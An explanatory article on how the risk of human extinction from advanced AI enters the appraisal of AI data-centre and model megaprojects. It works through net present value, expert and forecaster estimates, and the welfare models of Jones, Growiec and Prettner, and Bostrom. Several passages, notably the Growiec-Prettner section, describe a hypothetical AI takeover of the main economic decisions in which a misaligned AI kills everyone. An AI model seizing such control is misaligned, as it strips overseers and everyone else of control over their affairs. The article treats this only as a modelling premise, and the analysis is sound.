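# Existential risk from advanced AI in decisions to invest in AI megaprojects

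## What an AI megaproject is and why extinction is hard to include in its appraisal

An AI megaproject is a programme costing billions of dollars or more to build data centres, buy chips or develop frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). Companies, lenders, public funds and governments finance these programmes for profit, interest, jobs and national advantage. Some of the people who build the models believe the technology could kill everyone. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned prospective shareholders of "existential risks to humanity" in its stock market listing documents and plans to spend $518 billion on data centres and chips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*.

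An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as people surviving but losing control of their affairs for good. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm that humanity would survive. The difference matters to anyone with money at stake, because people can still sue, tax, regulate and collect debts after a catastrophe but not after extinction.

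Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure (buildings, machines and other long-lived assets) in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion in the whole year. Some of that pays for ordinary things such as Amazon's warehouses, but AI accounts for most of the growth. The research firm TrendForce forecasts that nine companies, including Oracle and four Chinese groups, will spend $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

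### Who decides on the money

Company boards approve the spending. Directors stand to gain if the company leads its market, and they risk their positions if it overbuilds or falls behind. Shareholders can vote directors out, but they mostly show approval or disapproval by buying or selling shares. In July 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised its planned spending for the year to as much as $205 billion, and its shares fell 7% the next day, as Mint reported in *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* (2026). Because of limited liability, shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares, while their possible gain has no limit.

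Lenders have become more important as the companies' spending has outgrown their income. Saxena (2026), in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, reported an equity analyst's projection that the four largest cloud companies will spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than the cash their businesses generate. That total looks low compared with TrendForce's forecast for 2027 alone, so the gap may be larger. Lenders ought to be the most cautious of the private parties, because they earn interest but no share of any windfall, and they lose the loan if the borrower fails.

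Suppliers sometimes invest in their own customers. For example, a chipmaker or cloud company buys shares in an AI laboratory, which spends the money on the supplier's chips or computing time. The supplier then gains from both its shares and its sales if the laboratory thrives, and loses both the investment and the orders if it fails. Governments offer land, tax relief, guarantees or direct funding in the hope of growth, tax revenue and military advantage. Of these parties, only governments are also responsible for the people who would suffer if something went badly wrong, and only they can forbid a project that others want to finance.

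### A ranking that does not change

The standard way to appraise a project starts from its expected return. The appraiser lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the payoff in each by its probability, and adds up the results. Money that arrives later is worth less than money in hand, which could earn something elsewhere in the meantime, so the appraiser shrinks future sums by a discount rate, usually the return on a comparable investment. Subtracting the initial cost then gives the net present value:

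NPV = −C + E₁/(1 + r) + E₂/(1 + r)² + …

C is the cost today, Eₜ is the expected income in year t, and r is the discount rate. If the result is positive, the project is expected to earn more than the alternative use of the money.

Suppose two projects each cost $100 and pay out after one year. Project A returns 20%, project B returns 8%, and the discount rate is 8%. A's net present value is 120/1.08 − 100, or about $11, and B's is zero. Suppose also that there is some probability that humanity dies out before the year ends, in which case both projects pay nothing.

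| Chance of extinction | Expected payoff of A | Expected payoff of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $120.00 | $108.00 |
| 10% | $108.00 | $97.20 |
| 50% | $60.00 | $54.00 |
| 90% | $12.00 | $10.80 |

A pays about 1.11 times as much as B in every row. The chance of survival multiplies both payoffs, so it cancels out when an investor compares them. An investor who is certain that humanity is safe and one who expects it to go extinct will both choose A.

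A 10% risk of extinction doesn't make A worse than the alternative investment, because neither would pay anything after extinction. A's net present value drops to zero if the risk is applied only to A. But the 8% discount rate represents what the money would earn elsewhere, and when those earnings are also reduced by a tenth, A is ahead again. Holding cash is no better, since nobody would be left to accept it. The risk favors only spending the money today, and that effect would show up in interest rates more than in the choice between projects.

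Economic models of the problem have the same structure. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) multiplies the whole value of a person's future by the probability of surviving, 1 − δ. Existential risks from other sources, such as asteroids, can go into the discount factor, the number the model uses to shrink all future benefits, because the decision-maker takes them as given and they work like impatience. The model treats the risk from AI separately because δ depends on how much people spend to reduce it, so they have to decide how much to spend.

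The shared risk of extinction cancels out exactly only when the two projects pay out at the same time. A steady risk of extinction acts like an addition to the discount rate. A 10% chance over a decade is about 1% a year, which would raise a rate of 8% to roughly 9%, and a higher rate most reduces the value of projects with distant payoffs. So if investors did take the shared risk into account, they would move money away from forests and tunnels and towards projects that pay back quickly. Those could well include a data centre full of chips that age within a few years.

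Now suppose that A itself makes extinction more likely. An investor who counts only money will still seldom switch to B. With a shared risk of 10%, A would have to add nine percentage points of its own before B paid as much on average (0.81 × $120 and 0.90 × $108 both come to $97.20). Hardly anyone would attribute that much risk to a single data centre. Suppose instead, as an invented example, that a $100 billion project with A's 20% return raises the chance of extinction by one in 10,000. The investor's expected payoff falls by $12 million, which is negligible for a project of that size. The expected number of deaths rises by 830,000, which is the added probability times the 8.3 billion people alive.

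Ordinary appraisal leaves out extinction because of those two numbers. It enters only if the investor counts both the project's own effect on the risk and what that effect means for people, including the investor. A private individual might balk at A out of self-preservation, but a company or a pension fund has no life to lose, and its managers' duties are financial.

### Three kinds of loss

An AI megaproject can go wrong in ways that fall on different people, and a method that handles one may be useless for another.

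Business failures cost the company and its backers money. Demand may fall short and leave a data centre half empty, or a model may misbehave and drive customers away. The Los Angeles Times reported that Anthropic drew nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue from two customers without long-term contracts, and that it disclosed this dependence in the same prospectus as the existential risk. Investors have good reason to study business risks because they bear the losses. Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, told Mint that the risk in building data centres seemed to her close to the level people accept whenever they buy shares. She may be right, but her judgment has no bearing on the risk of extinction. Business failure can even benefit outsiders. The financial historian John Turner calls this a "useful bubble", as when the public kept the railways built in the nineteenth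 century even though investors often lost their money.

An AI project can also harm outsiders, and the harm can exceed anything the company could pay. Such harm is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and is not in its price. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel of AI experts and practised forecasters between May and June 2026. According to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Damage of $100 billion is more than twenty times Anthropic's 2025 revenue. A company that hopes for a $2 trillion valuation could in principle sell new shares to cover the bill, but it would find few buyers just after causing such a disaster.

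A large enough catastrophe would cost more than an AI company could pay. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, over several rounds, on 24 risks from AI. For 18 of these risks, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10% under business as usual. Examples of catastrophic outcomes were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. US agencies value an expected death averted at about $10 million, so a million deaths would come to $10 trillion, five times the valuation that Anthropic is seeking. Victims and their governments would bear the losses that the company could not cover.

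An investor can lose no more than their stake, so on their books extinction would cost the same as an ordinary bankruptcy that wiped out the whole investment. It would leave no claimants, courts or insurers, and no competitors that had fared better. Threats of compensation claims, fines or lost reputation therefore add nothing to the investor's private loss from extinction, however well they deter smaller harms.

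### How likely people think extinction is, and why nobody can measure it

Estimates of existential risk from AI vary widely, and they often describe different events over different periods. The broadest evidence from AI researchers is a 2023 survey, which Kauk (2026) used as a comparison in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. Among the 1,321 researchers who answered the question on extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Answers ranged from 0% to 100%, with the middle 90% between 0% and 70%. The survey's organisers repeated it in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the results as forthcoming. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, whose median answer was 10%. Kauk thinks the models' answers probably reflect published polls and other human writing, so their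 agreement adds little evidence.

Some laboratory staff give higher estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, though he gave this as a personal view and called the risk from current models low (Financial Express, *'AI could kill all humans'*). Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reports two higher figures secondhand: about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. All three chose to speak in public, so their estimates are weak evidence of what a typical employee believes.

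Practised forecasters give much lower estimates. In a 2022 tournament, the median forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of predicting political and economic events. The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert estimate was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Extinction is a narrower event, so the same experts should consider it less likely.

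Other sceptics refuse to give a number. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. An insurer estimates the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. Human extinction has never happened, and nobody has yet built or lost control of a superintelligent machine, so there are no records to count. Nobody has observed a civilisation-ending asteroid impact either, but astronomers can estimate the risk of one because they have observed thousands of small impacts, and physics links an asteroid's size to how often it strikes. No comparable law connects small AI accidents with large ones.

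People have tried substitutes, such as the extinction of other species or the industrial revolution. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) compared several and found that the estimated chance of extinction by 2070 ranged from one in 10,000 to one in six, depending on which was used. Freitas Groff saw this as a reason for concern that does not rest on speculation. But the highest estimate is more than 1,600 times the lowest, which makes it hard for an investor to choose a figure for an appraisal.

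A forecaster's track record can't settle whom to believe either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who knows it equally well but never gives a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure of telling which one is better. They reposted the essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* and judged current estimates no more rigorous than those of 2024.

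Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is a strong reason not to treat any one figure as a measurement. It is a weaker reason to leave the risk out, because leaving it out has the same effect on a decision as setting it at zero, and no data support zero either. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the general difficulty an "evidence dilemma": early action may entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Evidence from smaller incidents may help in the meantime. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project in which AI systems forecast disasters that kill a thousand or more people, partly because the smaller disasters can be observed and might hold clues about the larger ones. This should improve estimates of harm to outsiders, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such evidence can tell us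 much about losing control of a machine more capable than people.

Including extinction can also distort an appraisal. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* argues that once human extinction enters a risk calculation, almost any cost looks tolerable, even though the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability. This objection applies to the 830,000 expected deaths in the example above, because that figure depends on an invented probability of one in 10,000.

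An appraiser would need to know how much a particular project changes the risk, but the surveys of researchers and the statements of laboratory staff concern the total risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's two scenarios come closest, with a gap of eight percentage points between slow and rapid progress. But that gap is for a catastrophe short of extinction and reflects AI development worldwide, and there is no agreed way to assign a share of it to one data centre or one loan.

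## How much extinction risk faster growth would justify

Economists have analysed extinction risk by imagining a social planner, a single decision-maker who chooses what is best for everyone. The planner decides whether the whole world should use a dangerous AI, so economists don't have to estimate how much one data centre adds to the total risk. Unlike an investor, the planner can't ignore extinction, because the planner counts everyone's losses.

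Charles Jones of Stanford University built the model that other papers start from. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024, he asked how long a planner should run an AI that makes people richer every year but might also kill them all. He later took the same approach to safety spending.

### When to switch the AI off

In Jones's first model, consumption per person grows at a rate g for each year that the AI runs, and each year also brings a probability δ of human extinction. After T years the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT), and consumption has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT). For simplicity, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, so T measures how heavily people use the AI and does not refer to calendar dates. Expected welfare is

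EU = e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀e^(gT))

where u(c) is utility (the benefit a person gets from a year of consuming c), N is the number of people, and ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero.

One more year of AI has a cost and a benefit. The cost is a probability δ of losing u(c), the whole value of being alive. The benefit is that consumption rises by a fraction g, which is worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the value of one extra dollar. N and ρ multiply both sides and cancel. The planner should therefore carry on until δu(c) equals g × c × u′(c), or, rearranged,

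v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. US agencies value an expected death averted at $10 million. Spread over the 40 years a 40-year-old might have left, that comes to $250,000 a year. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6 today. As people get richer, v rises, because an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more.

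Jones considers a growth rate of 10%, five times the usual American rate, and an annual extinction risk of 1%. The ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, is then 10, and the planner runs the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption instead of six. How long that takes depends on risk aversion, γ, which measures how fast the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. When γ is 1, utility follows the logarithm of consumption, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility.

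| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of AI | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

With log utility, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of human extinction in return for a rise in living standards about as large as the current gap between the United States and the poorest countries. With γ at 2, the planner stops after less than five years.

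If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ falls to 5. A year of life is already worth 6, so the planner never turns the AI on, whatever the value of γ. The cutoff is an annual risk of about 1.7%, which is the 10% growth rate divided by 6. Jones calls both values of δ "completely made up", but under log utility the planner runs the AI for 40 years if the risk is 1% and not at all if it is 2%.

In Jones's model, a safer AI does not always make the world safer. If the annual risk falls from 1% to 0.5%, the planner with log utility runs the AI for 140 years instead of 40, and the total chance of extinction rises to 50%. With γ at 2, the total rises only from about 4% to 5%.

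### Why extra wealth justifies so little risk

When γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit, however much consumption grows. With γ at 2, for instance, Jones's utility function is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's American average. Utility is 6 at today's average and can never exceed 7.

| Consumption | Utility, γ = 1 | Utility, γ = 2 | Utility, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
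| Twice today's | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| 55 times today's | 10.0 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Infinite | Infinite | 7.0 | 6.5 |

If γ is 2, the first doubling of consumption gives a person half of all the benefit that further increases could ever bring. That person risks losing a life worth 6 to gain at most 1 more. With log utility, the gains have no upper limit, so a large enough increase in consumption can make up for almost any risk of extinction.

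Jones tests this on the most extreme growth forecast, a "singularity" in which consumption becomes infinite at once. In this second model, the AI brings a single, immediate risk of extinction, and the planner accepts it up to the probability at which expected welfare is the same with the AI as without it. At γ = 2, infinite consumption raises utility from 6 to 7, which would justify a one-in-seven risk if the economy otherwise stood still. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would bring part of that gain anyway, so Jones's threshold is lower, at 7.1%. The threshold for an AI that brings growth of 10% a year is 4.9%, so making consumption infinite adds only about two percentage points. With log utility, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption, a result Jones finds unappealing.

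Most estimates from people's behaviour put γ above 1. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, treat 1.5 as realistic, but warn that this number describes how individuals spread their consumption over time, and that nobody knows whether it also describes how much danger humanity should accept. The same doubt applies to Jones's $10 million value of a life. Economists infer that value from what people pay to avoid small risks, and it may not apply to a one-in-three chance of everyone dying.

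### What longer lives do to the threshold

An AI able to raise growth to 10% might also help cure cancer and heart disease. Jones therefore assumes it cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The highest one-off extinction risks the planner would accept are then as follows:

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
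|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

A planner who would refuse a 5% extinction risk in exchange for higher incomes would accept a risk of more than 25% in exchange for longer, healthier lives. The ceiling on how much utility consumption can provide in a year doesn't limit the value of extra years of life, because each one adds a full year's utility. Jones describes mortality and existential risk as being "in the same units".

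Once AI is assumed to halve mortality, faster growth justifies little additional extinction risk. With γ at 2, Jones's formula gives a threshold of about 26% for halved mortality with no extra growth, and raising growth to 10% adds three percentage points.

The case for accepting a large risk depends mostly on medicine, and on people having no other way to get it. If ordinary research or a narrower, safer AI system could also halve mortality, the dangerous AI would add only faster growth, and the threshold would fall from 29% to about 4% by the same formula. Jones mentions protein folding and drug discovery as fields where AI already helps, and neither obviously requires an AI that could take over the world.

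### A threshold of 0.28%

Growiec and Prettner reach a far more cautious result with a similar model. They assume that transformative AI, which does every economically valuable task better than people, can speed up growth enormously only if it takes over the main decisions, because slow human managers and officials would otherwise hold growth back. In their model, if the AI that takes over is misaligned, meaning its goals conflict with human flourishing, it kills everyone immediately. If it is well aligned and stays so, people live on in an economy that grows by 30% a year, roughly as fast as computing power has historically grown. Without a takeover, the economy grows by 1.75% a year.

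With risk aversion of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, the planner accepts the takeover only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. At the same growth and discount rates, the threshold is 45% with log utility and about 0.001% with risk aversion of 2. (The paper's results table and discussion both give 0.28%, but one sentence in the April 2026 version misprints it as 0.0028%.)

These numbers fall much faster than Jones's as risk aversion rises because the planner places a much higher value on being alive. In Growiec and Prettner's model, a person's life has no value at some minimum level of consumption, and the published thresholds imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times that minimum. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, the minimum would be 85 cents a year. A year of life would then be worth about 430 times annual consumption, or about $17 million, compared with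 $250,000 in Jones's paper. If a year of life is instead worth six times annual consumption, as in Jones's paper, and everything else stays the same, the threshold rises from 0.28% to about 16%. Growiec and Prettner's tables vary growth, discounting and risk aversion but not the ratio of today's consumption to the minimum, so their claim that the results are robust does not cover changes in that ratio.

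The 0.28% figure is therefore weak support for a near-total ban. The general finding that bounded utility makes a planner less willing to risk extinction for wealth still holds, since even a 16% threshold is well below the 45% that log utility gives. Growiec and Prettner also leave longer lives out of their calculations, though they acknowledge that lower mortality from other causes would favour taking the risk.

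Their planner is also less protective of humanity than the 0.28% figure suggests. The planner accepts the AI even if extinction is certain, as long as it is at least 196 years away. At a 3% discount rate, everything after year 196 makes up only about 0.28% of the value of an endless future, so the planner treats certain extinction then as about as bad as a 0.28% chance of extinction now. The planner rejects an AI whose danger keeps growing with consumption, except when the risk is too small to show up in the calculation.

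### The deaths that delay would allow

Jones, like Growiec and Prettner, mostly asks whether to use the AI at all. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to start the debate about existential risk from AI, considers when to use it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares the choice to heart surgery. An operation may kill the patient at once, but without it the patient will die soon. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) might prevent most of those deaths.

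Bostrom counts only people already alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it at once raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. The inequality holds for any x below 97.1%. If the AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

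Much of the 97% comes from counting years in the very distant future. Bostrom discounts future years by 3% annually in a later version of the model, which lowers the limit to about 44%. He also allows for people caring less about their tenth century of life than about their next decade. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, even though it would leave their life expectancy unchanged.

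Waiting might make the AI safer, so Bostrom works out the best delay. Let m₀ be the annual risk of death now (1/40), m₁ the risk after a successful launch (1/1,400), p₀ the chance of catastrophe if the launch happens today, and r the rate at which safety research reduces that chance. Without discounting, the best delay is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Each year of waiting costs the lives of about 2.5% of the people who might have been saved, and it pays off only while safety improves by more than that. Suppose research removes a tenth of the remaining danger each year. At an initial risk of 5% the best course is to launch at once, at 20% it is to wait eight months, and at 50% it is to wait nine years. With 3% discounting, the last two delays become 2.6 and 11.3 years.

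Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after a superintelligent system exists but before anyone deploys it widely, because researchers can then test the system itself. In many of his scenarios, it is best to pause for months or a few years at that point. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. A badly run pause, for example, could drive the work into secret or military programmes.

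Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the argument in issue 445 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, in February 2026. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström fears that the argument will encourage Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to press on with AI development. Häggström thinks most people would laugh at the offer of a thousand-year life in exchange for a serious risk of dying in 2030. He cites no survey to support this, and Bostrom has none showing that they would accept. Häggström also faults Bostrom for not mentioning people's consent.

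Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made a related objection in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He argued that besides long and pleasant lives for themselves, people want their children to do well and the world not to end, and that Bostrom's calculations mostly omit such wishes. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours delay while concern for ageing parents favours speed. He agreed that the wish for the world not to end needs a separate analysis, which he has not carried out.

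Another commenter asked why superintelligence should be the only route to longer lives. Bostrom finds that the best pause is longer if mortality falls before the launch. He writes that it might make sense to wait 50 years for a safer AI if people became confident that most age-related decline would end within five years anyway. But he gives no probability for such a breakthrough, and he said in the discussion that progress has been slow so far. His argument depends on that probability as much as Jones's 29% depends on the corresponding assumption.

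### Whose losses count

The same arithmetic adds up years of life and ignores who gets them, so it can justify an outcome that almost nobody would accept. Bostrom notes that his chance of catastrophe can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Killing 96% of people for certain so that the remaining 4% live for 1,400 years would then count as an improvement, because it gives an average of 56 years per person, compared with 40 now.

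Jones's planner also treats the certain death of a tenth of humanity as equal to a 10% chance of extinction, because each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. Jones points out that many people think extinction is worse and that taking this view seriously would lower the thresholds. If, for example, the planner gives extinction a value as far below zero as the future without AI is above it, then with γ at 2, the threshold for 10% growth falls from 4.9% to 2.5%, and the threshold for growth and halved mortality falls from 29% to 17%. The planner would need a much stronger aversion to extinction to reject every gamble.

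Zero may also be the wrong value to assign to the outcome when AI goes wrong. A commenter on LessWrong argued that a near miss could leave most people alive but in permanent servitude to whoever controlled the machines, which might be worse than death. Existential risk includes such outcomes, so an investor cannot directly compare a published estimate of it with Jones's threshold, which is for extinction only.

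Bostrom's calculation leaves out people not yet born. In 2003, he considered humanity as a whole and showed that very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced existential risk. The two positions are consistent because waiting carries different risks in each case. People now alive die at a rate of about 2.5% a year, whereas the main risk to humanity is that a war, a pandemic or some other disaster ends the species first. If that chance of extinction were 0.1% a year (a hypothetical figure) and a successful AI removed it, Bostrom's formula would give a delay of 29 years in the case where it now gives eight months.

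In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) considers this tradeoff from humanity's perspective and still finds that accepting an extinction risk of a few percent could be rational. He adds that selfish decision-makers who value their own survival should be willing to accept even larger risks.

How much people care about future generations is disputed. One participant in the debate over *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* cited falling birth rates and a survey in which people, when asked plainly, did not rate extinction as uniquely bad. But another pointed to rules that require nuclear waste to stay contained for hundreds of years. Bostrom thinks governments act more as if they served present citizens than as if they served everyone who might ever live, which may well be true but doesn't settle whether they should.

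Jones includes future generations, and giving them more weight can raise or lower his threshold for acceptable extinction risk. If AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, a lower discount rate reduces the threshold at γ = 2 from 7.1% to 3.1%, because a patient planner can wait for ordinary growth and has more to lose. If AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the threshold from 30% to 91%. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so with fewer deaths the population grows faster forever, and the future with AI counts about eleven times as much as the future without it. If instead the same number of people are born each year and live twice as long, the planner still accepts up to 50%. Both the 91% and the 50% depend on adding up everyone's years of life, so someone who cares more that humanity continues than how many people are alive at once has no reason to accept either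 figure.

Assuming a single planner also hides disagreements between living people. In Jones's model with γ at 2, the average American wants the AI left off if the annual risk exceeds 1.7%. Someone who consumes half as much would tolerate 4%, and someone who consumes twice as much less than 0.8%, because poorer people have less to lose and more to gain from growth. Bostrom adds that the old and the sick have reason to hurry, since they may not live to see a later launch.

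The few people who decide are mostly rich, so by this reasoning they should be more careful than average. Growiec and Prettner think the opposite is likely, because the careers and public statements of political leaders and AI executives suggest that they are unusually willing to take risks. The models also assume that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate, but a founder or early shareholder can expect far more than an average share of the gains, and a poor person who would accept the gamble in theory may receive much less.

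### Using the models to judge an investment

Jones's rule also works for small changes, so an investor can apply it to a single project. In the earlier invented example, a $100 billion project raises the chance of extinction by one in 10,000. With v at 6, the planner would approve it only if it permanently raised everyone's consumption by at least 0.06%, which is $24 a year for the average American. The project's 20% return is $20 billion, a one-time gain of about $2.40 for each person alive. Customers might gain far more than the investors do, and a medical discovery could be worth more still, but the project's net present value includes neither. A high return is therefore weak evidence that a project benefits the public enough to justify the danger.

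The models are more useful for judging companies' arguments. A forecast of enormous wealth should not persuade an investor to accept much more extinction risk than a forecast of ordinary rapid growth would, unless the investor believes the benefits of wealth never tail off. A promise of cures deserves more weight, but it needs evidence that the particular project would bring them sooner and that a safer system could not.

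These models don't establish an acceptable probability of extinction. The 5% median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers is almost exactly Jones's threshold for 10% growth with γ at 2. The superforecasters' 0.38% is well below that threshold but above Growiec and Prettner's 0.28%. If AI also halves mortality, both forecasts are far below Jones's threshold. An investor could therefore justify nearly any decision by choosing among published models and forecasts.

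Bostrom argues for developing AI quickly but pausing just before deployment. By then, the company would have spent the money for its data centre but not yet earned most of it back. Interest would fall due during the pause, and the chips would age. A company that had borrowed on the assumption of immediate sales might be unable to afford the wait. An investor who uses Bostrom's argument to defend financing a data centre should therefore check that the financing would cover a pause.

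All of these models also assume a planner who can stop everyone from building the AI, which no investor can do. If a pension fund or a bank refuses funding, the company may pay slightly more for capital or raise it elsewhere. The planner's thresholds apply to the whole risk from AI, but an investor's refusal removes only the risk from development that would not have gone ahead without that investor.

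## How much to spend on reducing the risk

If refusing to finance AI mostly means that someone else finances it, a government or investor can still pay to make it safer. In the 2025 paper on existential risk, Jones assumes that people will build advanced AI anyway and asks how much would be worth spending on safety. The decision-maker is an average American who cares only about people now alive and chooses how much income to give up to reduce the risk.

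### Covid-19 and the price of a life

Jones starts with the pandemic, in which Americans gave up economic activity worth about 4% of GDP when they faced a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high, which suggests spending a similar share of GDP on AI safety. Jones gives this comparison little weight because there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

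Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, argues in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* that Covid-19 killed identifiable people and the cost of fighting it was well defined, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what the money would buy. Lashkari suggests climate change as another comparison. Its probabilities are easier to predict, and the United States spends roughly 0.6–1.2% of GDP on it.

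Jones's second argument is based on the $10 million that US agencies assign to averting one expected death (the value of a statistical life). At that price, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person ($85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP per person. This is an upper limit, because it assumes the money removes the whole risk.

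### The rule and the baseline

To allow for safety work that only partly succeeds, Jones derives a rule for s, the best share of income to spend:

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here δ is the extinction risk, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%, and V is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. If a life is worth $10 million and the average American consumes $56,000 a year, V is about 180. With a risk of 1% and an η of 0.01, which Jones considers low, the rule gives safety spending of 1.8% of GDP.

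The full model also specifies how the risk responds to money. If people spend X years' worth of GDP in total, the remaining risk is

δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^X]

where δ₀ is the risk with no safety work, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and ξ is the fraction of that removable share that one year's GDP would eliminate. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, and the danger arrives after ten years. Spending a whole year's GDP would therefore lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and no amount of money could push it below 0.5%.

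Jones's answer is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following:

| Assumption changed | Optimal spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP eliminates four-fifths of it | 12.5 |
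| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2 |
| Future people count, in numbers equal to those alive now | 29.5 |

The optimal amount to spend on safety work is lower when the work is very ineffective, because it is poor value, and when it is very effective, because a smaller budget removes most of the risk.

Nobody knows the right inputs, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the share of it that spending could remove from none to all, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs, zero in 33.1%, and between the two in the remaining 1.8%.

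### When to spend nothing

The best budget is zero if even the first dollar costs more than the safety it buys. Jones's approximate condition for this is

ξ × T × W < 1

where T is the number of years until the danger arrives and W is what it would be worth to eliminate all of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. After ten years, a 40-year-old has about 30 years left, which Jones values at about 120 years' consumption. Half of 1% of that is 0.6, so the baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above the cutoff. Spending would drop to zero if safety work were five times less effective, if a fifth as much of the risk were removable, or if the initial risk were 0.1%.

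But T doesn't belong in the condition. Spending a year's GDP on safety halves a risk that would be worth 0.6 of a year's GDP to eliminate, so people get back only 0.3 of a year's GDP, however many years they spread the spending over. The model measures the value of a life in years of consumption and compares it with one year of safety spending, although the spending lasts ten years. The 15.8% baseline has the same flaw. Spending at that rate for ten years adds up to 1.58 years' GDP and removes two-thirds of a risk that would be worth only 0.6 of a year's GDP to eliminate.

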